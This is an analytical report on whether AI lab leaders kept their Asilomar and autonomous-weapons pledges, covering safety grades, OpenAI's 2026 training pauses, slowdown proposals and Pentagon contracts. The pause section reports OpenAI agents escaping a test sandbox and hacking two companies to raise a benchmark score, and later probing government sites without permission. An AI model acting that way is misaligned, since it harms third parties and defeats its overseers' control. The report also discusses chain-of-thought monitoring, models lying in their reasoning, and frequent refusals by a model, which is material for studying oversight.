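The signers became less open about how their systems worked. OpenAI left the size and design of GPT-4 out of its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been wrong. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Secrecy about designs can be good for safety, as Sutskever had argued to Musk in 2016, but delaying papers for commercial reasons only reduces transparency.

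They did better on safety research. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing safety practices. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their systems and threats to them. Principle 5 calls for this sort of cooperation, but companies give up little by joining. The four companies founded the forum five days after promising the White House that they would create or join such a body, so government pressure is a better explanation for the forum than Asilomar.

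In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's testers. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

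Both companies took a risk by letting a rival publish flaws in products they were selling. The risk was limited because the models were already public and neither company had to delay a release. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken rules against using the model to build competing products. The two companies could evidently cooperate on safety while quarrelling over business. This is encouraging for Principle 5, though the experiment did not create a standard that either company had to meet.

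That July, Legg had joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere in writing a paper about chain-of-thought monitoring, which Sutskever endorsed. Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so a second system can check it for signs that the model is planning something forbidden. The paper warned that some kinds of training could make the reasoning unreliable for this purpose, for example by rewarding a model for reasoning that merely looks harmless. It asked developers to consider this danger before changing how they train models. A company that took the advice might give up a more capable or cheaper model, but it would keep a tool for finding faults in its own products.

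### FLI's grades

FLI now grades companies on their safety work. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, partly through a questionnaire to the companies, and independent reviewers turn the evidence into grades on the American scale from A+ to F. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives these results for the companies of the main signers in July, with Anthropic for comparison:

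| Company | Signers in senior posts | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None known | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | Altman | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, Legg | C | C | B- | D |
| xAI | Musk | D | F | D | F |

Of the six areas, information sharing is the closest to Principle 4, and existential safety, which covers preparations for controlling extremely capable systems, is the closest to Principle 22. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety. The overall grades also suggest that a leader's signature is a poor guide to a company's performance. Anthropic came first although its leader is not a known signer, and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, finished ahead of Musk's.

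FLI is not neutral, since it campaigns against building superintelligence. A company can also raise its score on the index by publishing documents. The reviewers did not grade Microsoft or Safe Superintelligence, so the index leaves out Suleyman and Sutskever. But xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is too large for FLI's opinions to explain, since all the companies face them equally.

The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the four did pause development a few weeks later.

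### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test of hacking skills. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

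In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a good deal of other work on Astra. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

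OpenAI estimated that the monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models under observation. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. Staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

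Part of this depends on the written reasoning that Legg and his co-authors wanted to protect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

OpenAI gave something up by pausing, and it did so for safety. It also did more than its closest competitor, Anthropic, which had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if the models' abilities outstripped safety work, so he either felt bound by an earlier promise or wanted people to think he did. He most likely meant the promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness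 Framework*, which requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level. That framework is far more specific than anything Altman signed at Asilomar.

OpenAI had other motives too. The agents had attacked two companies, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and angry customers. Several senior people in safety and ethics had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more researchers would have left. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike legal trouble.

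The second pause began on 20 September, after OpenAI found that its agents had again gone beyond their instructions, this time by accessing government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts it as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October. During the pause, it delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but also more inclined to take unauthorised actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

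Holding back a finished product because of a safety test is the opposite of cutting corners. But OpenAI had to pause again only a month after describing its improved security, so the August measures had not been enough. Neither pause involved cooperation with competitors, who were free to carry on.

### An agreement to slow down

By late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research done by AI could speed progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. The statement says each company faces intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing everyone. The signers include Amodei and Pachocki and, according to Willison, Sutskever. Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, notes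 that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another laboratory, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. FLI had wanted something similar in 2015. But by 2026 the researchers had gone well beyond agreeing that safety deserves study and were telling each other that they might have to slow down.

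The pressure they described is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, each gets a result worth 3. If both rush, each gets 1, because an accident is more likely. If only one rushes, it takes the market and gets 4, while the careful one gets nothing. Each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 1 instead of 3. Friendship between their leaders helps only if it makes them care about each other's results or trust each other's promises. Otherwise the labs need a way to detect rushing and punish it.

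OpenAI's pauses suggest that the dilemma was less severe than the statement implied, at least for short delays. The company stopped some of its most important training for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn, and remained one of the leading companies. These pauses don't show that it could have stopped for a year without falling behind.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for companies to pace their development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had signed FLI's letter in 2023 but had stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and in the evening Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. All three had signed the Asilomar Principles and had spent years competing, and they endorsed a slower pace within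 nine hours. Amodei had attended the Asilomar conference too, but none of the three mentioned it in those posts.

Amodei's most concrete proposal was to let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories with "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to do this at once and that Altman said OpenAI would follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, such evaluators could tell each laboratory whether the other was rushing, but they could not punish it for doing so.

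Altman also gave up, or at least postponed, selling shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. That would be a large sacrifice if safety was the main reason, but companies delay share sales for many reasons. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A slower schedule would have eased that shortage.

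Others suspected a political motive. Congress was under pressure to act before the midterm elections, and a voluntary slowdown might prevent stricter laws. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know the proposal was an attempt to shape regulation in their favour, or an election stunt.

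The companies had a legal reason to hesitate. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to release AI models more slowly can look very much like that. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would require a waiver. The companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, a request the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

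Nobody at Asilomar seems to have allowed for antitrust law when they wrote Principle 5. Competitors can usually agree on how to test a product for safety, but an agreement on when to release it is much harder to defend legally. A promise to test for six months, however, has much the same effect as an agreement on timing.

The government did help with the safer kind of agreement. In early December the White House said that AI companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia among the companies, and reports that they also set January dates for standards on controlling AI and for reviews by their boards. It took government involvement for Altman's, Hassabis's and Musk's companies to finally agree to something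 with a deadline that outsiders could check, and that deadline has not yet passed.

### AI systems that build AI systems

Principle 22 covers systems "designed" to improve themselves, so a company might have claimed that its self-improving system was an unintended result of commercial development. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that can research and build its own successor is about as close to what Principle 22 describes as a real product could be, so OpenAI can no longer make that claim.

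OpenAI had already said in its *Preparedness Framework* that if a model reached the critical level for self-improvement, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it can do AI research better than the best people, or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 rate for several months. This commitment is far stronger than Principle 22 because it specifies a threshold and an action, although OpenAI decides when a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

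OpenAI published evidence in November that AI was speeding up its research. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe this evidence as similar to a recent Anthropic report but less alarming. OpenAI set out its latest safeguards that same week, on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

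These measures are arguably strict enough that OpenAI now complies with Principle 22 at least in part. But OpenAI introduced them only after two sets of incidents, when its agents were already doing a large share of the work. Cutting a model off from the internet also does little to address the subtler danger that an AI doing research might build flaws into its successor that people fail to notice. Addressing that danger requires monitoring and alignment research, and in August OpenAI wrote that it needed stronger evidence before its largest training run could go ahead.

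The law is again part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company will comply with Californian and European rules, and it covers some risks from models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as a model evading oversight. An AI system that improves its successors would do most of its work inside the company, where product safety rules hardly apply.

Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At the end of November, its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Perhaps he meant the ordinary use of AI to write code, and the October finding used a stricter definition. The difference matters because Google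 DeepMind's safety framework calls for a formal safety review before large-scale internal use of a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, so no review is due if the company says there is no great acceleration.

Hassabis and Legg have therefore accepted a version of Principle 22 in their company's rules, but Google still decides when those rules apply. The standards body that Hassabis proposed in July could take over some of those decisions, because its voluntary reviews might eventually become binding, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports. However, the body would test models before their public release, which may be too late if a company has already used a model for months to build the next one.

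Musk's company, xAI, has done the least on safety. In its 2025 framework, it proposed to judge the danger of losing control of a model partly by how often the model lied on a single benchmark, and it would accept a model that lied in just under half of the cases. Its engineers would learn little from such a test about whether they could trust the model to design its successor.

Amodei suggested in September that governments could set a "speed limit" on self-improving AI, and compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. He ranked it among the hardest agreements to reach, because the United States would need China to accept it too. Without such an agreement, each laboratory decides for itself how fast its AI systems may improve their successors.

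## Did the signers keep out of autonomous weapons?

Most of the lab leaders who promised to keep out of autonomous weapons seem to have done so, but Musk probably broke his promise in early 2026, when two of his companies entered a Pentagon contest to develop swarms of attack drones. Google DeepMind made the same promise, and now supplies the US military on terms under which it could break that promise without knowing. Weapons are the clearest test of whether the signers kept their word because their promises about them grew more specific. In 2015 they asked governments for a ban, and by 2018 they were promising not to help build the weapons.

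### From a ban to a promise

On 28 July 2015, half a year after the Puerto Rico meeting, researchers announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at one of the field's main conferences. The signers gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit a set description. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people choose the targets. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap, spread to terrorists and dictators, and end up as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

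Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, lists Hassabis and Musk among the notable signers of an open letter supporting a ban. Neither man promised anything about his own work in signing it, so a signer could have built such weapons until governments banned them without contradicting the letter.

In 2017 the signers of Principle 18 asked for less, since they wanted only to avoid an arms race. Principle 16 even leaves room for the weapons, because it lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and a general who decides to let a drone pick its own targets has made that choice. Musk and Suleyman went further that August, when they signed a letter to the United Nations from 116 roboticists and AI researchers. According to the World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017), the press release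 called for an international ban, but the letter itself was more cautious.

In July 2018, the signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agreed that "the decision to take a human life should never be delegated to a machine". They called for laws and said that, since there were none, they would "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

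DeepMind signed as an organisation, and "Google DeepMind" appears first among the organisations on the Future of Life Institute's list. The first four individuals are Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk, followed by Jeff Dean of Google. Google itself, OpenAI, SpaceX and Tesla are not among the organisations.

| Text | What the signers wanted or promised | Signers include |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Hassabis, Musk |
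| Principle 18, January 2017 | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk, Altman, Sutskever, Dean |
| Pledge, July 2018 | No part in developing, making, trading or using them, and no support for it | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk, Dean; DeepMind as an organisation |

Dario Amodei is not among the prominent signers of any of the three documents, and Altman and Sutskever are not among those of the 2018 pledge. Thousands of less prominent people signed, so these men could appear lower on one of the lists, but FLI put the famous names first and is very unlikely to have overlooked the head of a leading AI company.

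### What the pledge leaves open

FLI's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), defined lethal autonomous weapons more fully than the pledge did. The definition covers weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without any human making the final decision to use lethal force. It excludes drones under human control. It also excludes systems that only defend against other weapons, since "lethal" implies killing a human.

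Suppose an army wants software for armed drones. In one version, an operator watches the video and presses a button to fire. In another, the software marks 20 people as enemy fighters, and an officer looks at each case for a few seconds before approving the strike. In a third, a commander orders a swarm to kill every fighter in a valley, and the drones identify the fighters themselves. Only the swarm clearly falls under the pledge. A signer could build the second system without breaking the pledge because the officer still makes the final decision, even though the software has in effect chosen the targets.

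A signer can also work on most military uses of AI: analysing intelligence, planning campaigns, writing tools for cyberattacks, running surveillance and shooting down incoming missiles.

The hardest word to interpret in the pledge is "support". Someone who writes targeting software for the swarm clearly supports it. It is less clear whether a company supports it by selling an army a general-purpose language model that the army then builds into the swarm. A steelmaker is not usually held responsible for every use of its steel, but an AI company may know much more about what its customer intends, and often sends engineers to help. Neither the pledge nor the press release settles this question, which hardly mattered in 2018 because language models could not have done the job.

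The pledge has no inspectors, no penalty and no procedure for leaving. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, thought it could still work by shaming developers of autonomous weapons and so changing public opinion, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That makes the pledge stronger than Principle 18, because a journalist can check whether someone has joined a particular weapons project, unless the project is secret.

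### Google's weapons clause

Google had already been through a dispute over military work when DeepMind signed. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter in the spring of 2018, and some resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew its contract, which was due to expire the following year. Six days later it published AI principles ruling out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

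Google's withdrawal from Maven came before FLI's pledge, so the pledge cannot explain it. The pledge also would not have covered Maven, because human analysts reviewed what the software found. By threatening to leave, Google's employees got more from the company than the pledge would have required.

DeepMind gave up nothing further by signing the pledge in July. Its owner, Google, had ruled out the same work a month before, in a clause that also covered weapons fired by a human.

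On 4 February 2025 Google removed the clause and instead promised, in its new principles, appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Hassabis explained the change in a blog post with James Manyika, another Google executive. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and said they believed that "democracies should lead". They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

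Hassabis did not break the pledge by doing this, since he had never promised that Google would keep a policy. But his reasoning is hard to reconcile with the letter he signed in 2015. Its signers warned that if one major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be virtually inevitable. The usual answer is that rivals will push ahead anyway, leaving democracies without such weapons vulnerable to dictatorships that have them. This is a serious argument, and the war in Ukraine had made it more persuasive since 2018. But the same reasoning also sustains arms races, and Hassabis did not explain why he no longer accepted the opposing argument.

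The pledge had been redundant for nearly seven years, until the removal left it as the only public promise against autonomous weapons that Google's AI laboratory could not rewrite by itself.

### OpenAI's change of policy

OpenAI made a similar change a year earlier. Until 10 January 2024 its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. The company deleted those words but still told customers not to use its models to develop or use weapons. It also said it was already working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American arms company, to improve systems that shoot down drones. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the four were to develop AI workflows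 for national security missions.

None of this broke a promise that Altman is known to have made. Even the pledge would have allowed defence against drones, and Principle 18 is too vague to rule out any contract. OpenAI's own rule had been stricter than anything in FLI's texts, but OpenAI could drop it at any time.

### The drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a six-month contest, with $100 million in prizes, for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* (Manson, Bloomberg, February 2026) reported that SpaceX and xAI were among the handful of competitors selected. In the first of five phases, competitors would write software to coordinate drones in the air and at sea, which they would then test on real vehicles. Later they would develop "target-related awareness and sharing"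 and finally everything from "launch to termination". When the contest opened, a defence official said that how people and machines interacted would directly affect the systems' "lethality and effectiveness".

The Pentagon wanted drones that could pursue a target autonomously. Musk could argue that the person who speaks the order is still in control, which would be true of an order to hit one particular truck. But the same software could accept an order to attack anyone leaving a building. Several people familiar with the contest worried about this possibility, and some defence officials thought that generative AI should only translate commands and never control the drones.

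Musk signed as a private person and SpaceX did not sign, but this is a poor defence, because he runs SpaceX and could hardly keep a promise not to participate in developing a weapon while his own company developed it. The better defence is that the facts are incomplete. Manson relied on unnamed sources, the companies did not comment, and her report covers the start of the contest, before anyone had built a weapon. Even so, entering a contest whose final phase runs from launch to the end of an attack was probably a breach, because Musk had promised to stay out of development as well as use.

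OpenAI supported a competing bid by Applied Intuition, another technology company, in a more limited role. According to the submission, OpenAI's models would only turn a commander's words into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Those limits kept OpenAI closer to the 2018 pledge than Musk's companies, although Musk had signed it and OpenAI had not.

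Google entered the contest but left in February after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. This is the best candidate for a case where the pledge held a signer back. By leaving, Google gave up a chance at the prize and the orders that might follow, and Gemini, the model it would have used, comes from the laboratory that signed. But nobody has reported that the reviewers mentioned the pledge, and they had other reasons for caution, including Google's experience with Maven.

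By then Musk had changed his mind about drones in general. In November 2024 he posted a video of a drone swarm and mocked the "idiots" still building crewed fighter jets. In a speech on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named him as a leader of Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare, with the politician Newt Gingrich and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which relays reporting by The Intercept, adds that Hegseth also announced a military command for autonomous and robotic weapons in that speech. Tiarsmith's *Pentagon Taps Elon Musk To Help Military Decide Which Weapons To Build* (2026) notes that SpaceX already holds $8 billion in defence contracts, which the study could affect.

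Advising on future wars is not in itself a breach. But if Musk recommends that the United States build weapons that choose whom to kill, he will plainly be supporting their development. The study is due in late January 2027.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic took the most expensive stand against autonomous weapons, though its leader is not known to have signed any of the three texts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means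 of stopping it from breaking these terms.

In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from military business, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

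The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The department's underlying position was more reasonable, because elected governments answer to voters for how they fight, and a company that can forbid lawful uses of a weapon has some power over policy without being elected. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belonged to the department and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

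The department's position was weak because it relied on the word "lawful". No American law bans autonomous weapons, so a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses has agreed to autonomous weapons too. The Pentagon's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this can allow a weapon to choose its targets, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. But he did not share the moral position of the 2018 pledge. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, that present AI was not reliable enough for them, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to improve its reliability. A signer of the pledge could not have made that offer in good faith, because the signers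 had promised to take no part in developing such weapons. Bloomberg reported in March that Anthropic had also pitched unsuccessfully for the swarm contest, with a proposal that left targeting to people.

President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products on the afternoon of 27 February, and Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" that a company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but noted that the department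 remained free to choose its suppliers.

A month later, on 25 September, Anthropic lost the other case. The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the department's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the decision. The ruling covers the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

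By then the victory in San Francisco had little practical value at the Pentagon. MeriTalk reports that the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based systems to other suppliers by June. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department planned to finish the move by 30 September.

Anthropic lost the customer by keeping its limits, so it gave up more to keep a promise than any signer did. FLI's texts don't deserve the credit, because Amodei argued from what Anthropic's tests had shown about Claude, and the company said that giving way would contradict its founding purpose.

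### What the other labs accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and he said the Pentagon had accepted them. The contract language OpenAI published allowed the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This prohibition adds very little, because it applies only where the rules already require human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models on its own terms in the cloud, with its safeguards in place and cleared staff involved, which gave it some practical influence that Anthropic had lacked. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March over the deal.

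xAI also agreed to classified use, and in late April Google did the same. Google accepted "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web. The Jerusalem Post, carrying a Reuters report, describes a clause under which the AI system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions by the government, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes the terms as similar to those of OpenAI and xAI.

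Neither OpenAI nor Altman is known to have signed the 2018 pledge, so it does not apply to OpenAI's agreement. Musk did sign it, so xAI's agreement could count against him, but selling a chatbot for general military use is a far weaker case than the swarm.

Google DeepMind's position is the most awkward of the three. In 2018 it pledged never to support the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google now promises that such use should not happen without "appropriate" oversight, which suggests that it may happen with that oversight. If an officer approves a mission and Gemini then helps a swarm choose its targets, the military could call the oversight appropriate, while the signers of the pledge would say that a machine had made the decision. Nobody has shown that Google DeepMind has broken its pledge, but it has given up the means of making sure that it doesn't.

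The day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 600 of its employees sent a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that they named lethal autonomous weapons as one of those uses. Pichai went ahead with the deal. About 4,000 signatures had been enough to end a contract in 2018, but the 2026 protest was smaller and Google no longer had a weapons clause to break.

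### Who held the signers to the pledge?

Journalists occasionally brought up what the signers had signed. When the news about the drone swarms came out, Tangermann's *Getting Swarmer* contrasted Musk's bid with the pledge he had signed in 2018, and quoted the pledge. Manson and The Decoder cited the 2015 letter, which is weaker evidence against Musk because it only asked for a ban. Bengio had expected the pledge to work through this kind of public criticism, but it had no visible effect on Musk, whose customer, the Pentagon, wanted the drones.

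Employees had more power over the companies but seldom seem to have used the pledge. When about 200 people at DeepMind asked Google in 2024 to end its military contracts, they appealed to Google's AI principles. That was sensible at the time, since the principles covered more kinds of military work than the pledge and bound the whole company. But Google could weaken their argument by revising the principles, and it did so nine months later.

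In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a Microsoft engineer, interrupted Suleyman's speech at the company's fiftieth anniversary, told him he should be ashamed, and accused Microsoft of selling AI weapons to the Israeli military. Microsoft fired her. Reporters had found that Israel used Microsoft's services to process intelligence that helped it choose targets, with officers making the final decisions. The pledge does not cover that use under FLI's definition, and Suleyman ran Microsoft's consumer products, so there is no good case that he broke it. Aboussad's complaint shows that the pledge leaves out much of what people object to in military AI.

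One signer, Jeff Dean, publicly defended the limits. In March 2026 Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, joined dozens of Google and OpenAI employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. They signed as individuals, and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms the following month.

The Future of Life Institute did not rely on the signatures either. On the day of Hegseth's deadline, it published a statement by Tegmark that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted legislators to write the red lines into law.

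## Why did the organisers turn to public campaigns and law?

FLI's leaders turned to public campaigns and law mainly because they came to think that even lab leaders who shared their worries would not slow down while competitors kept going. They had kept reporters out of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference so that the people building AI could speak freely. In 2023 they wrote in an open letter that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", several of whom had attended FLI's conferences.

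### California's endorsement

FLI's first success with legislators was a resolution that required nothing of anyone. In 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, proposed ACR 215, which supported the Asilomar Principles as "guiding values" for AI and AI policy. To promote it, he told Techwire that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles, and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. The State Senate passed the resolution by 39 votes to 0 on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018).

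Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the resolution "legislation" but says that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". A resolution of this kind is a formal statement of the legislature's opinion. The governor doesn't sign it, and it creates no duty or penalty. If a Californian company had started training a self-improving AI system without safety controls the day after the legislature endorsed the principles, it would have ignored Principle 22, but no regulator could have fined it, and nobody could have sued it, for defying the resolution.

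In 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, proposed a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 0 that August, in a batch of uncontroversial business. It never left the Senate's judiciary committee, so California has endorsed the principles only once. The record of the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) lists no organisation in support or opposition. The resolution would have required only that the Assembly's chief clerk send out copies.

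Its supporters may not have read the principles very closely. Hoover's statement lists fairness among them, and the committee's staff wrote that the principles encourage uses of AI that benefit the environment. None of the 23 principles mentions the environment, and fairness comes up only in a research question about the legal system.

Lab leaders' responses to a binding bill are better evidence of what they would accept. In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Google and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it, although it would also have applied to xAI. The governor vetoed it.

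### Did the principles influence the OECD?

FLI says on its website that people broadly recognise the Asilomar Principles as "formative" to many later efforts to govern AI. The most specific claim is that they influenced the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute* states this as fact.

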